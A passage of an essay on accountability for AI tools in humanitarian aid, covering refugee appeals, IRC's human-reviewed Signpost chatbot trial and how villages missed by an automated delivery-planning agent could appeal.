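An opinion piece in The National, published in June 2026, uses two refugees' stories to show why appeals matter. Razia, in a Rohingya camp in Bangladesh, was wrongly removed from a food register. A chatbot passed her case to a human decision-maker, and she was back on the list within a day. Azmat, an elderly man, could not update his biometric data and lost his aid, with no one to turn to. The piece gives no source for either story, so they are best read as illustrations.

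Even as illustrations, they show that the chatbot helped Razia mainly by finding someone with the power to restore her rations. If it had only answered questions, she would have ended up like Azmat.

One set of tests gives some evidence of how far such a tool could handle complaints alone. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026), the research chief of the International Rescue Committee describes testing an AI assistant for Signpost, its information service for people in crisis. Over six months in four countries, the share of answers that staff judged acceptable rose from 52 to 77 percent. Because nearly one answer in four still failed, a human checked every reply, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model. Staff still reported working about 70 percent faster. These are the organisation's own figures, and answering questions differs from judging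 appeals, but the results suggest that an agency could keep people in charge of complaints and still save time.

Unlike Razia, who knew she had lost her rations, the villagers may not know that a convoy was ever coming. Annan says the International Rescue Committee will soon pilot a tool in Somalia that finds children missing from census records and adapts delivery routes as conditions change. If the tool overlooks a settlement, nobody there will know about the decision, so they won't know they could appeal it.

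An agency could tell the local partner whenever it cancels a delivery, and the partner could tell the village. Armed groups would learn much less from these notices than from announced dates of future deliveries, which they could use to rob the trucks.

The villagers should also be able to appeal against the missed delivery without having to identify which plan was wrong. By the time they complain, the agent may have replaced that plan five times, and an officer could truthfully say that the decision is no longer in force. Asking whether the village received its food avoids this problem. An officer with a small food reserve could then send a truck the same day, and investigators could find out later what happened to the bridge report.
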